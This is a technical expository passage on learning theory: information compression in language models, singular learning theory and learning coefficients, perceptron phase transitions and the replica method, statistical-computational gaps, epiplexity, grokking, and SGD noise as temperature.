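*Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) returns to the original form of the theory and applies it to language models. A prequential code is lossless because the receiver recovers every label exactly, whereas lossy compression permanently discards detail, as when a 25-megabyte photograph becomes a 3-megabyte JPEG (an example from Conklin's 2026 companion essay, *i am, myself, a lossy compression*). The hypothesis is that a language model keeps only the details of a text that help predict what comes next.

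Counting bins for every neuron would need far too much memory in a model of this size. Conklin and colleagues instead compared the direction of each activity vector with 100 random directions and divided the vector among them, with larger shares going to the closer directions. They used the entropy of these shares, averaged over layers, in place of the binned entropy. They took the last one to four tokens of a passage as X and the same number of tokens after it as Y, because longer sequences are too rare to count.

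Conklin and colleagues followed OLMo2, a family of models whose developers publish versions saved during training. The models with 7 and 32 billion weights first gained information about the following text. Around the time the loss levelled off, they began to lose information about the preceding text. The model with 1 billion weights completed the first phase but then drifted away from the supposed optimum. Conklin and colleagues suggest that small models lack the capacity to compress so much text. Two models from the older Pythia family showed the opposite pattern, as the one with 1.4 billion weights compressed while the one with 6.9 billion was still expanding. The Pythia models had trained on much less text, so capacity could matter relative to the amount of data, but this explanation came after the result.

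Across 47 finished models, the ratio I(T;Y)/I(X;T) had a correlation of 0.52 with average scores on six benchmarks. The ratio came from ordinary web text, so it contained no information about the test questions. Its correlation with how well models follow precise instructions was only 0.07. The information about which of two answers people had preferred correlated more strongly with the average score, at 0.76. The models differ in many other ways, so these correlations don't show that making a model compress more would improve it.

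The claim that the models approach *optimal* compression is harder to support. Nobody can compute the true bottleneck curve for natural language, so Conklin and colleagues used the straight line on which the two kinds of information are equal. They acknowledge that this limit is generally looser than the true one. The argument for this limit also requires X to be the whole preceding text. When X is only the last few tokens, a layer can use earlier words to predict the next one, so the ratio can exceed 1. Some of the four-token estimates cross the line, and Conklin and colleagues attribute this to sparse data.

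The objection of Saxe and colleagues also applies here, because the random directions are part of the measurement, not the model. Using 50 directions instead of 100 changed the values, but the two phases still appeared. This is some evidence that the phases don't depend on the number of directions, although the method still ignores the length of every activity vector.

Conklin's essay motivates the theory with the observation that training compresses tens of terabytes of text into a few gigabytes of weights. The experiments instead measure how much of a passage remains in the model's layers as the model processes it. That amount can be very small even when the weights store the entire training set, as in the encoder with a table of memorised labels.

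## Networks with redundant weights, where the Bayesian free energy sets the code length

The classical estimate of the information a model's weights gain from n examples is ½ ln n nats per weight. It works well for the coin, where one weight and eight tosses give 1.04 nats. Coding the tosses with the best weight takes another 3.01 nats, and the total of 4.05 is close to the Bayesian free energy of 4.28. The estimate is far too high for networks such as those of Blier and Ollivier, partly because many settings of a network's weights compute the same function, and a sender need not tell the receiver which of them training found.

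### Why counting weights fails

The estimate comes from Laplace's approximation. Near the best weights of a well-behaved model, the loss is shaped like a bowl. After n examples, the posterior probability of a setting of the weights falls off roughly as e^(−nK), where K is the amount by which its average loss exceeds the best possible. Settings therefore stay plausible while K is below about 1/n. In a bowl, K grows as the square of the distance from the bottom, so each weight can move by about 1/√n. With d weights, the plausible region has a volume proportional to n^(−d/2), and minus its logarithm is (d/2) ln n. The steepness of the bowl only adds a constant, ½ ln det H, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss.

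This argument requires that different weights give different predictions and that the loss curves upwards in every direction. Statisticians call a model regular if it meets both conditions and singular if it doesn't. Neural networks are singular. For example, if the weight on a neuron's output is zero, the weights on its inputs can take any value without changing the predictions. The loss is flat in those directions, so det H is zero and the "constant" is minus infinity.

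A coin model with one weight too many shows the same thing on a small scale. Let the probability of heads be ½(1 + w₁w₂), with both weights between −1 and 1. If the coin is fair, every setting with w₁ = 0 or w₂ = 0 is perfect, so the best settings form two crossing lines instead of a single point. Near the lines the excess loss is about ½w₁²w₂² nats. (The factor of ½ affects only the constant term, so the calculations below leave it out.)

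### The learning coefficient

The mathematician Sumio Watanabe worked out what replaces the classical formula and founded singular learning theory on the result. His expansion of the Bayesian free energy is

F = nL(w\*) + λ ln n − (m − 1) ln ln n + a remainder that stays bounded as n grows

Here L(w\*) is the average training loss at the best weights, λ is the learning coefficient and m is a whole number called the multiplicity. In regular models λ is d/2 and m is 1, so the formula reduces to the classical one.

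Both numbers describe how the volume of nearly optimal weights shrinks. Let V(ε) be the share of all settings whose excess loss is below ε. For small ε,

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (ln 1/ε)^(m−1)

After n examples, only weight settings with an excess loss below about 1/n remain plausible, so averaging the likelihood over the prior gives roughly the best likelihood times the prior volume of those settings, V(1/n). The negative logarithm of V(1/n) is λ ln n − (m − 1) ln ln n plus a constant. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) also describes λ as the number of extra bits needed to halve an error that is already small.

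The redundant coin can be compared with an ordinary bowl-shaped loss, w₁² + w₂², on the same square of weights. For the bowl, the weights with excess loss below ε form a disc of area πε. For the coin, the weights below the same threshold satisfy |w₁w₂| < √ε, so w₂ can range up to √ε/|w₁| on either side of zero. Integrating this range over w₁ gives an area that contains a logarithm.

| | Bowl, w₁² + w₂² | Crossing valleys, w₁²w₂² |
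|---|---|---|
| Share of settings with excess loss below ε | (π/4) ε | √ε (1 + ½ ln 1/ε) |
| Learning coefficient λ | 1 | ½ |
| Multiplicity m | 1 | 2 |
| Leading terms | ln n | ½ ln n − ln ln n |
| Leading terms at n = 1,000,000 | 13.8 nats | 4.3 nats |
| Exact value for a uniform prior | 14.1 nats | 5.0 nats |

Both models have two weights, but the code length is 9.5 nats shorter for the model with crossing valleys. The smaller λ accounts for 6.9 nats of the difference and the multiplicity for 2.6.

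Most losses aren't so easy to integrate. In 1964 Heisuke Hironaka proved that suitable changes of coordinates always turn a function of this kind into a product of powers, u₁^(2k₁) u₂^(2k₂) and so on, and multiply volumes by a factor u₁^(h₁) u₂^(h₂) and so on. λ is the smallest value of (h + 1)/2k over all the coordinates, and m is the number of coordinates with that value. The valleys already have this form, with k = 1 and h = 0 for both weights, so λ = ½ and m = 2. For the bowl, setting w₁ = u and w₂ = uv turns the loss into u²(1 + v²) and multiplies areas by |u|, so k = 1 and h = 1 for u, which gives λ = (1 + 1)/2 = 1.

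Finding the coordinates is so hard that mathematicians know exact coefficients for only a few kinds of model. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara, 2026) gives an algorithm for any polynomial loss with two weights. It applies the algorithm to small networks that reuse the same two weights in every layer and square the output of each neuron. When both weights are zero, the coefficient is 3/4 for one layer and 3/124 for five, even though the number of weights is the same.

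### A two-part code as short as the Bayesian one

A Bayesian code averages over all settings of the weights, so the sender doesn't have to choose one. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Einar Urdshals and colleagues prove that a two-part code, which names a particular model, can match the Bayesian code's length to within a bounded remainder. They assume that the examples are drawn independently from a distribution that the model can represent exactly. The two-part message is then longer than one coded with the true distribution by λ ln n − (m − 1) ln ln n, plus the remainder.

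1. Sender and receiver agree on a finite list of distributions, such that everything the model can represent is within a relative entropy ε of some entry.
2. Each entry gets a codeword whose length is minus the logarithm of the share of settings that come within ε of it. Functions that many settings compute therefore get short codewords.
3. They make ε proportional to 1/n. A finer list would lengthen the codewords to record differences that n examples can't reveal, while a coarser one would add more to the corrections than it saved on the codewords. With ε at this size, using the nearest entry instead of the true distribution adds only a bounded amount to the corrections.
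4. The entry that the sender picks is close to the true distribution, and the volumes around the two differ by at most a constant factor. The volume law then gives the length of the codeword.

The last step treats relative entropy almost like a squared distance, which is valid only if no outcome's probability falls below some fixed minimum.

With a million examples and ε set to one millionth, nearly optimal settings fill 0.79% of the square in the crossing-valleys case, so the codeword takes 7.0 bits. In the bowl case, it takes 20.3 bits. This code doesn't send every weight, unlike the two-part codes that Blier and Ollivier tried, but the sender would have to know volumes that nobody can calculate for a real network.

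### Measuring the coefficient with noise

Physics offers a way to measure λ without calculating any volumes. At temperature T, a setting with excess loss ε has a probability proportional to e^(−ε/T). If the volume below ε grows as ε^λ, the average excess loss is

∫ ε^λ e^(−ε/T) dε / ∫ ε^(λ−1) e^(−ε/T) dε = λT

In a regular model, the average rise in the loss at temperature T is ½T per weight, as in the equipartition theorem. Lau and colleagues credit LaMont and Wiggins with observing that the learning coefficient is a heat capacity. To estimate it, one can add random noise to a trained network's weights at a known temperature, record the average rise in the loss, and divide by T.

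The method estimates a local learning coefficient by running SGD with random noise added at each step and a pull back towards the trained weights. The pull keeps the sampling near one minimum, and the coefficient can differ from one minimum to the next. The theoretically recommended temperature is (ln n)/n. Miki Aoyagi had derived the exact coefficients for deep linear networks, which have no activation functions, and the estimates were accurate for such networks with up to 100 million weights.

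The estimates were much less accurate for the networks with two repeated weights. With one fixed choice of settings, Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues found that the estimates were 9.7% too low for one layer and 75.2% too low for five, although the order from most to least complex was right.

The temperature is one source of error. According to *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026), lowering it reduces the bias only logarithmically and makes the estimates noisier, while raising it too far lets the sampler move into another basin. For the crossing valleys, where the true coefficient is 0.5, exact averages over the square give 0.31 at a temperature of 1/30 and still only 0.42 at the recommended temperature for a million examples. For the bowl, both temperatures give 1.00.

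### Rounding the weights of language models

Urdshals and colleagues then asked whether the coefficient predicts how coarsely one can round a network's weights. If a rounding cell of width h has to fit among the settings with an excess loss below ε, its volume h^d cannot exceed V(ε). Ignoring the multiplicity, the number of bits needed per weight is then about

b = (λ/d) log₂(1/ε)

They tested this on Pythia, a family of language models trained on the same text in the same order, whose developers published versions saved during training. The models had 14 million to 6.9 billion weights, and the saved versions ran from step 2,000 to step 90,000. The recommended temperature gave unstable estimates, so they used 1/30 instead. For each version they ran four chains of 100 or 200 noisy steps, which took about 3.5 hours on one GPU for the largest model.

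To measure compressibility, they clipped extreme weights at the point that raised the loss least and rounded the rest to evenly spaced levels. They then found the fewest levels that kept the rise in loss within 0.5. Over large stretches of training, this number rose linearly with the estimated coefficient. The linear fit accounted for at least 98% of the variation in each model, and other limits on the rise in loss gave similar curves.

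This is a strong candidate for a case where the sciences support each other. Watanabe's λ comes from Bayesian statistics, the volume law connects it to code length, and the measurement uses a thermal average. Rounding involves neither a temperature nor a posterior, so the experiment could have found no relation, or the opposite of the expected one.

The relation did not hold everywhere. The linear fits exclude the versions that deviated from them, and the rounding procedure failed at step 90,000 for two of the small models. A cruder method that never clips weights gave worse fits. When Urdshals and colleagues compressed the models by replacing weight matrices with products of smaller ones, versions with a higher coefficient mostly tolerated less compression, but the curve for the largest model went flat late in training. Adding random noise in proportion to each weight gave the expected trend,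 but adding noise of the same size to every weight gave a more complicated one, probably because the weights change in size during training. Removing attention heads, the components that pass information between words, had such erratic effects that the researchers did not plot the results against the coefficient.

### How much the straight line supports

A high correlation between the coefficient and the number of levels is easy to get because both rise during training. Urdshals and colleagues report that plotting the number of levels against the training step gives similar curves, so anything else that grows steadily might fit about as well. A harder test would compare networks trained in different ways, at the same step, and check whether the coefficient predicts which of them tolerates the coarsest rounding. Noise and rounding also both disturb the weights, so the correlation could arise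 because networks become more fragile during training, even if singularities play no part.

The formula for b also predicts far too small an effect. At ε = 0.5 it reduces to λ/d, so in a model with 6.9 billion weights, raising λ by 200 should add 3 × 10⁻⁸ bits per weight, too little to change the number of levels. The formula makes λ proportional to the number of bits, which is the logarithm of the number of levels. The straight line in the results instead relates λ to the number of levels itself, although both relations could look straight over a narrow range.

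The argument behind the formula, which the paper calls less formal, compares volumes when it should compare shapes. Suppose the loss is w₁² and w₂ has no effect. With ε at one millionth, the formula gives 5 bits per weight, half as many as for the bowl. But w₁ still has to be accurate to about a thousandth, which takes 10 bits, and a grid with equal spacing uses another 10 on w₂. The theorem's code would save the bits used on w₂, but ordinary rounding cannot. The straight line is therefore an empirical finding suggested by the theory but not implied by the theorem.

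The estimates are hard to take literally. Urdshals and colleagues report coefficients in the hundreds for Pythia and list this as a serious problem. With λ at 200 and a hundred billion tokens of text, λ ln n is less than a kilobyte, which is too little to describe a working language model. At a temperature of 1/30, even an estimate of 100 means that the noise raised the average loss by 3.3 nats. If this is per token, as the paper's definition of the loss implies, the sampler was visiting networks that predict text very badly, whereas λ describes weights that are almost as good as the best. Urdshals and colleagues argue only that estimates made with the same settings are comparable across the training of one model.

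Watanabe's expansion also applies to a fixed model as the number of examples, n, grows without limit. Its remainder stays bounded, but it can be proportional to the number of weights. For a bowl-shaped loss with a billion weights and 20 billion examples, the leading term is 11.9 nats per weight. If every direction were 10,000 times flatter, the remainder would fall by 4.6 nats per weight, more than a third of the leading term.

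The coding theorem requires a model that can represent the data distribution exactly, and no language model does this for human writing. Watanabe's results hold under a weaker condition, but Lau and colleagues say it is unclear how reasonable that condition is for real data. The theorem also assumes independent examples, while successive words depend on each other. Urdshals and colleagues treat each block of 2,048 tokens as one example, but still call the independence assumption a severe weakness for language.

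Even where the theory holds, a low coefficient does not always mean a simple function. Joar Skalse objected in 2023 that it is circular to explain a network's preference for simple functions by its preference for low coefficients. Lau and colleagues agree, and construct a model whose single weight w blends a simple function, with share w⁸, and a random lookup table, with share 1 − w⁸. The coefficient is ½ for the simple function and 1/16 for the table, because the eighth power makes the output almost insensitive to w near zero. At a million examples, the simple function takes 6.9 nats to specify and the table 0.9. They conjecture that low coefficients correspond more closely to simple functions in real networks, because the weights there act more like a program's source code than a control that blends two fixed functions.

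The last difficulty is that engineers don't train networks by sampling from a posterior. Participants in *My impression of singular learning theory*, a forum discussion, doubt that ordinary training tends towards places where valleys cross. They also ask why it would matter, since every point on the valley floor gives the same function. One reply is that training stops before it reaches the floor, and near a crossing more of the surrounding settings are nearly right. In the redundant coin with a million examples, 42% of the posterior lies in the central 1% of the square. This share grows slowly, reaching only 69% with a trillion examples. A sceptic adds that if such fine geometry were essential, networks should have predicted worse when engineers switched to less precise arithmetic.

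Lau and colleagues acknowledge that the coefficient's role is proven only for Bayesian learning. Their evidence for ordinary training comes from ResNet18, an image network they trained on CIFAR-10. Larger steps, smaller batches and more momentum were each associated with a lower estimated coefficient and better accuracy on new images, even though most of the training losses had fallen to zero.

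## Phase transitions in learning, and problems where the data suffice but no fast method is known

Watanabe's formula applies to a fixed network as the number of examples grows. Statistical physicists usually let the network grow too, keeping the number of examples per weight fixed. A very large network can then undergo a phase transition, as matter does. Water cools gradually until it reaches 0 °C, where it freezes. Similarly, in some learning problems, the error on new data falls gradually as examples are added, then suddenly drops to zero at a specific number of examples per weight.

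### Counting the students that remain

The standard example is the perceptron, a network with a single neuron. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and outputs the sign of the sum. In the teacher-student version, a teacher with N weights, each +1 or −1, labels αN random inputs. A student of the same form then looks for weights that reproduce the labels. Its error on new inputs depends only on its overlap r with the teacher, which is 1 if all their weights agree and 0 if half of them do. Malatesta, Passalacqua and Zecchina (2026), in *On the robustness of noisy solutions in non-convex neural networks*, give the formula:

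ε(r) = arccos(r) / π

A student that agrees with the teacher on 85% of the weights has an overlap of 0.7 and an error of 25%.

About e^(N s(r)) students have overlap r, where s(r) is the Shannon entropy, in nats, of a coin that lands heads with probability (1 + r)/2. Each example eliminates a share ε(r) of them, so the expected number left after αN examples is about

exp{N [s(r) + α ln(1 − ε(r))]}

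The entropy term favours students unlike the teacher, because there are more of them. The other term, which acts like energy in physics, penalises them for their errors. The table gives the bracketed sum for three values of α.

| Overlap with teacher | Error on new inputs | α = 1 | α = 1.4 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | −0.277 | −0.347 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 0.157 | −0.005 | −0.046 |
| 0.7 | 25% | 0.131 | 0.014 | −0.015 |
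| 0.9 | 14% | 0.044 | −0.018 | −0.034 |
| 1 (the teacher) | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With 1,000 weights, about a million students with an overlap near 0.7 still fit 1,400 examples, but almost certainly none fit 1,500. The examples rule out students with an overlap near 0.9 earlier, because there are relatively few of them and even small differences from the teacher cause many errors. Changing just 1% of the teacher's weights raises the error to 6%. Once the last students near 0.7 are ruled out, only the teacher is left, so the error drops abruptly from about 25% to zero.

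*Phase Transitions of Neural Networks* describes the same jump for a student trained with a lot of noise. This student minimises a free energy αε(r) − T s(r), where T is the strength of the noise, and the jump happens when α/T reaches about 1.7. If the weights can take any value, a student can always move slightly closer to the teacher, and the error typically falls smoothly.

A related question is how many random labels a perceptron can fit. In 1988 the physicist Elizabeth Gardner calculated a capacity of two examples per weight for continuous weights, which agrees with what Thomas Cover had proved by counting in 1965. For weights of ±1, *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025) gives the limit as about 0.833 examples per weight. The limit cannot exceed 1, because N one-bit weights cannot store more than N random bits.

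### The replica method and its proof

The count above is an average over all possible training sets, which can be misleading. If one training set in a hundred leaves a million students and the others leave only the teacher, the average is about 10,000, but the typical number is 1. The other students disappear at α = 1.448 by the average count, but earlier for a typical training set.

The average of the logarithm describes a typical training set much better, but it is hard to calculate. Physicists who studied disordered magnets found a way round this, the replica method, which starts from the identity

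ln Z = limit of (Zⁿ − 1)/n as n shrinks to zero

Here Z is the number of students that fit the examples. The calculation has four steps.

1. For a whole number n, Zⁿ counts groups of n students, called replicas, that all fit the same examples. Averaging over the examples gives a formula that depends only on the overlaps between replicas.
2. Assume that every pair of replicas has the same overlap.
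3. Find the overlap that dominates when N is very large.
4. Treat n as a continuous number and let it shrink to zero.

Several of these steps lack a justification. A function known only at whole numbers can be extended to zero in many ways, and the method lets N grow before n shrinks, though the order may matter. The assumption of equal overlaps can also fail. Malatesta and colleagues used it to calculate the number of examples per weight above which no m students can all fit the data at a given distance from each other. Beyond some m, the calculated threshold rises with m. The true threshold cannot rise, because any group of ten such students contains a group of five. They attribute the error to the assumption.

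The replica method gives the right answer for the teacher-student perceptron. Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues (2017; final version 2019), in *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, proved the replica formula for a broad class of single-layer models with random inputs. They assume that the learner knows the distribution of the teacher's weights and how the labels are generated from them, but not the weights themselves. Their proof gradually changes the original problem into an easily solved one, in which the learner sees each weight separately through noise, and tracks the free energy along the way. Reeves and Pfister (2019), in *Understanding Phase Transitions via Mutual Information and MMSE*, describe their own proof for the linear case.

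For weights of ±1, the formula gives a jump to zero error at α ≈ 1.249. Physicists had predicted this decades before the proof, so a method from physics made a testable prediction about statistical inference that turned out to be correct.

The formula also gives the code length of the labels. A Bayesian learner that starts by considering all 2^N students equally likely gives the observed labels a probability equal to the share of students that fit them. The code length in bits, which is also the learner's Bayesian free energy, is therefore N minus log₂ of the number of students left. At α = 1.249 the code length reaches N bits, an average of 0.80 bits per label, and then stops growing because the learner can predict every further label.

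### Enough data but no fast method

With 1,000 weights, about 1,249 examples determine the teacher, but checking every possible student would mean trying 2^1000 (about 10³⁰¹) settings of the weights. The best known fast method is approximate message passing. It uses the examples to repeatedly update an estimate of each weight and its uncertainty, with a correction that stops each estimate from reinforcing itself. Barbier and colleagues calculate that it finds the teacher only above α ≈ 1.493, or about 1,493 examples for 1,000 weights.

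The replica formula also explains this second threshold. It gives a free energy for each possible overlap with the teacher, and message passing can stop only where that free energy is flat. Between the two thresholds, the free energy is lowest at the teacher but has another local minimum at a lower overlap. Message passing starts with no information about the teacher and gets stuck at that local minimum, much as very pure water can stay liquid below 0 °C. The local minimum disappears at the second threshold, 1.493. Physicists had calculated this number long before, but hadn't connected it with any algorithm.

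Information theory alone does not capture this gap. Above 1.249 examples per weight, the entropy of the teacher's weights given the examples is essentially zero, however long it takes to find them. The gap is larger for another rule, where the label depends on whether the size of the weighted sum exceeds a cutoff. When the cutoff makes both labels equally common, the data determine the teacher at exactly one example per weight, the fewest possible with one-bit labels. Message passing does no better than guessing below 1.36 and finds the teacher only above 1.566. *The committee machine* (2018) found a large gap in networks with two layers and many hidden neurons.

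A learner may not need to find the teacher exactly, however. Malatesta and colleagues describe four ranges for the perceptron with weights of ±1.

| Examples per weight | Students with no training errors | What fast methods can find |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.154 | one wide cluster and many isolated students | a student in the cluster |
| 1.154 to 1.249 | isolated students only | students with a few training errors |
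| 1.249 to 1.492 | the teacher only | students with a few training errors |
| Above 1.492 | the teacher only | the teacher |

In the two middle ranges, a wide cluster of students with a few training errors remains. In simulations, a version of message passing that tolerates errors could reach this cluster, and the students it found still predicted well. Requiring a perfect fit would have made the search much harder. The value 1.154 comes from a replica calculation and is only an upper limit on where the difficulty begins.

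These results also show that equilibrium physics can wrongly predict how hard learning is for algorithms. If every training error carries the same penalty, isolated students dominate the equilibrium distribution at every temperature, which suggests that learning is always hard. But algorithms don't have to sample from that distribution, and they find the wide clusters even though these contain a negligible share of the students.

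### How good is the evidence that a problem is hard?

No one has proved that a fast method for the gap is impossible. For most problems of this kind, such a proof would also show that P differs from NP, which no one knows how to prove. Computer scientists instead prove that certain types of algorithm fail. *Computational Complexity of Statistics* (Wein, 2025) surveys the most popular approach, which measures a problem's difficulty by the degree a polynomial in the data must have to solve it.

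His main example is a random network of n people in which each pair knows each other with probability ½, except for a hidden group who all know each other. Finding the group is possible in principle once it has about 2 log₂ n members, but known fast algorithms need about √n members. For a million people, these numbers are 40 and 1,000. Low-degree polynomials in the network's connections, such as the number of triangles, which has degree 3, provably fail when the group is much smaller than √n. They include most of the best algorithms for problems of this type.

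This evidence has exceptions. Suppose there are 10,000 unknown bits and many equations, each specifying whether the sum of three of them is odd or even. The task is to tell whether the right-hand sides come from a hidden solution or from coin tosses. Low-degree polynomials need about a million equations, while Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving linear equations, needs only slightly more than 10,000. But if a small share of the equations is wrong, elimination stops working, and researchers believe the problem really is hard.

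Lattice methods have crossed other supposed barriers. They look for short vectors in a regular grid of points, usually with the Lenstra–Lenstra–Lovász (LLL) algorithm. One problem is to find a vector of +1s and −1s hidden in a random d-dimensional subspace of n-dimensional space. Low-degree polynomials need d to be well below √n, but LLL works up to d = n − 1. In phase retrieval, the learner sees the size of each measurement but not its sign. *On the Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Single Periodic Neurons* (2021) gave a lattice method for this problem that needs fewer samples than message passing, which many researchers had thought optimal among fast methods.

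These successes depend on data without noise. *Lattice-Based Methods Surpass Sum-of-Squares in Clustering* (2021) reports that even a tiny amount of noise breaks its algorithm. The perceptron's labels are also free of noise, but lattice methods don't carry over to it directly because they rely on measurements with many exact digits, and a perceptron label is only a sign.

The general rule fails even for problems that tolerate noise. In 2018 Samuel Hopkins conjectured that for symmetric problems of this kind, no fast algorithm succeeds where polynomials of slightly more than logarithmic degree fail. *The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (Kothari, 2025) refuted a version that also covers slower algorithms, and *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (Mao, 2026) refuted the standard one. *Low-Degree Method Fails to Predict Robust Subspace Recovery* (2026) gives another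 case where the method fails. The method still has a long record of correct predictions, so a gap like the perceptron's remains plausible, but this evidence is weaker than a proof.

### Epiplexity

If what can be learned from data depends on computing time, a measure of information should depend on it too. Finzi and colleagues propose one called epiplexity. Consider all programs P that assign probabilities to the possible values of the data X, and can do so within T steps. Let P\* be the program that minimises the expected length of a two-part code:

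|P| + average of log₂ [1/P(X)]

The epiplexity of X is the length of P\*, and the time-bounded entropy of X is the second term for P\*. Epiplexity measures the structure an observer with limited time can use, and time-bounded entropy measures what still looks random to that observer.

A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a long string that no fast test can distinguish from coin tosses. Suppose it turns 1,000 random bits into a million. The output's Shannon entropy is at most 1,000 bits, but Finzi and colleagues prove that for a fast observer its time-bounded entropy is close to a million bits and its epiplexity is close to a small constant. The proof assumes that such generators exist, as most cryptographers believe. Transforming data with a fixed procedure can therefore increase its time-bounded entropy, which is impossible for Shannon entropy.

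Their experiments measured entropy and epiplexity by training networks. In one, a row of 64 cells, each on or off, changed 48 times under a fixed rule, and a network had to predict the final row from the first. Rule 15 produces simple patterns, which the network learned almost at once, so both quantities were low. With rule 30, the network learned nothing, so entropy was at its maximum and epiplexity was near zero. With rule 54, the loss kept falling as the network learned more patterns, and epiplexity was high. The programs for all three rules are about equally short, so Kolmogorov complexity would hardly distinguish them.

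More computing time can also reduce epiplexity. Some networks could work through the intermediate rows of rule 54 one by one. Above a certain compute budget, these networks suddenly did better than the others, probably because they had learned the short rule itself, and the measured epiplexity fell sharply.

In another experiment, networks learned from the same chess games written in two orders, with the final position either after the moves or before them. Shannon entropy doesn't depend on the order, but the games were harder to predict and had higher epiplexity when the position came first, perhaps because the network had to infer how the position could have arisen. After further training, networks that had seen the position first were better at judging which side was ahead and about equally good at chess puzzles. Text had more epiplexity than chess games, and small photographs had the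 least, with over 99% of their information looking random. Finzi and colleagues suggest that text's higher epiplexity helps to explain why training on it is useful for so many other tasks. They warn that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee that the structure is relevant to a given task.

The theory proves only that the epiplexity of some data grows at least as fast as the logarithm of their length, which is far less than these experiments suggest. The definition of epiplexity also limits how long a program may run but not how long it takes to find. For a perceptron with a fixed teacher, a program that contains the teacher's N weights runs very fast, even when no known fast method can find those weights from the examples. The measurements partly avoid this problem because the program being measured includes the training run that produces the network.

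### Sudden generalisation in trained networks

Grokking, the delayed generalisation during which DeMoss and colleagues measured complexity, often looks like a phase transition. A steep curve isn't enough to establish one, because a phase transition strictly exists only in the limit of infinite size, and a finite system changes smoothly, though sometimes very quickly. It is clear what has to grow in the perceptron, but in a trained network it could be the number of weights, the amount of data or the difficulty of the task.

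Physicists distinguish two main types of phase transition. In a first-order transition, such as freezing, the system jumps between two states that can coexist. A continuous transition has no jump, but fluctuations grow without limit as the system gets larger. Noa Rubin, Inbar Seroussi and Zohar Ringel calculated that grokking is first-order in simplified two-layer networks. Their simulations also showed mixed phases and hysteresis, where the state depends on the direction of change, according to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025). That paper extends the idea to language models, using statistics based on the Poisson distribution to follow the change. The extension is an analogy, because the calculation for two-layer networks doesn't cover transformers or language modelling.

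*Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) also starts from a model simple enough to calculate. A penalty on large weights creates low-accuracy states separated from better ones by barriers, and noise in training eventually carries the network across. The logarithm of the waiting time should be proportional to the batch size divided by the learning rate. Taken literally, this means that doubling the batch size at a fixed learning rate would lengthen an escape of 1,000 steps to a million. This prediction is easy to test, but so far the delay before escape has come from deliberately trapping the minimal model, and the evidence from nonlinear networks is preliminary.

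In *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the most careful test on ordinary networks. They trained a small Transformer to add modulo a prime p, which they treated as the size of the system. They varied p and the share of possible sums used for training, with 50 random starts for each combination. They measured how organised the network's internal activity was by comparing the variance in its five strongest directions with the variance in all the others.

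In a true transition, the curves for a suitable ratio of averages over the runs should cross at the same point for every size, and the differences between runs should keep growing with size. The curves crossed at a training share of about 39% in a first set of experiments with 13 primes, and about 42% in a finer set with six primes up to 397. The peak variation between runs fitted a power law much better than a curve that levels off. If each of the six primes contributed one peak, the reported score implies that the power law's squared error was about 16 times smaller.

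This is better evidence than a single steep curve, but the sizes span less than a factor of ten. Bi and colleagues also rejected only one kind of smooth change. Its curve can't rise faster than in proportion to p, so variation that grew quickly at first and levelled off beyond p = 397 would fail the same test. Training stopped after at most 40,000 steps, and networks close to the boundary may need longer, in which case part of the boundary reflects the time limit.

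The experiment also concerns the amount of data rather than training time. It compares networks late in training, whereas grokking was named for a sudden improvement during a single run. *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks* (Wang, 2026) follows training over time, using the sizes of bursts in the gradients of models at eight scales. An effective dimension calculated from these bursts passes through 1 as generalisation begins. Wang interprets this as self-organised criticality, in which a system moves to a critical point without anyone tuning it, as some physicists believe happens with earthquakes.

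That interpretation is hard to reconcile with the idea that a network stays behind a barrier until noise pushes it across. The data from Bi and colleagues do not settle the question. The ratio became negative for the two largest primes, as expected in a first-order transition. But such a transition should also split the runs near the boundary into two distinct groups, one organised and one not, and they found only one group.

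## Whether training noise acts like temperature

Explaining grokking as an escape over a barrier treats the noise in training as a kind of heat. The noise comes from the random batches, because the slope of the loss on one batch differs from the slope on all the examples. A higher learning rate makes the resulting random movements of the weights larger, much as heating a liquid makes a grain of pollen in it move more. But thermal motion follows laws that random motion in general need not follow, so researchers can test whether training noise follows them too.

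### How far a weight strays in a valley

Suppose the loss depends on one weight x as ½ax², where a is the curvature of the valley. With learning rate η, each step of SGD is

x → x − η(ax + noise)

where the noise has mean zero and variance σ². A step multiplies the variance v of the weight by (1 − ηa)² and adds η²σ². In a steady state these two effects cancel:

v = (1 − ηa)² v + η²σ², which gives v = ησ² / [a(2 − ηa)]

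The average excess loss is ½av. When ηa is small, this is

excess loss ≈ ησ²/4

The curvature has dropped out. The table gives exact values for η = 0.1 and σ = 1.

| Curvature a | Variance of the weight | Average excess loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5.00 | 0.0250 |
| 1 | 0.053 | 0.0263 |
| 10 | 0.010 | 0.0500 |
| 19 | 0.053 | 0.500 |

Valleys with curvatures of 0.01 and 1 have nearly the same excess loss, although the weight varies much more widely in the flatter one. Similarly, by equipartition, a stiff spring and a weak one at the same temperature both store ½kT on average. If excess loss is treated like the spring's energy, kT corresponds to ησ²/2, where η is the learning rate and σ² is the variance of the gradient noise. Doubling the batch size halves σ², so the temperature is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. The analogy breaks down in steep valleys, and the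 weight never settles when ηa, the learning rate times the curvature, reaches 2.

Yaida (2018), in *Fluctuation-dissipation relations for stochastic gradient descent*, derived a more general result that needs very little physics. If the distribution of the weights w has stopped changing, a step must leave the average of |w|² as it was. A step with batch gradient g changes |w|² by −2η w·g + η²|g|², so

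average of w·∇L = (η/2) × average of |g|²

In a quadratic valley, with w measured from the bottom, the left side is twice the excess loss, so the excess loss is η/4 times the mean squared gradient. This holds for any noise and any step size, in or out of equilibrium, as long as the distribution is stationary. An excess loss proportional to the learning rate is therefore weak evidence that training resembles a body at thermal equilibrium.

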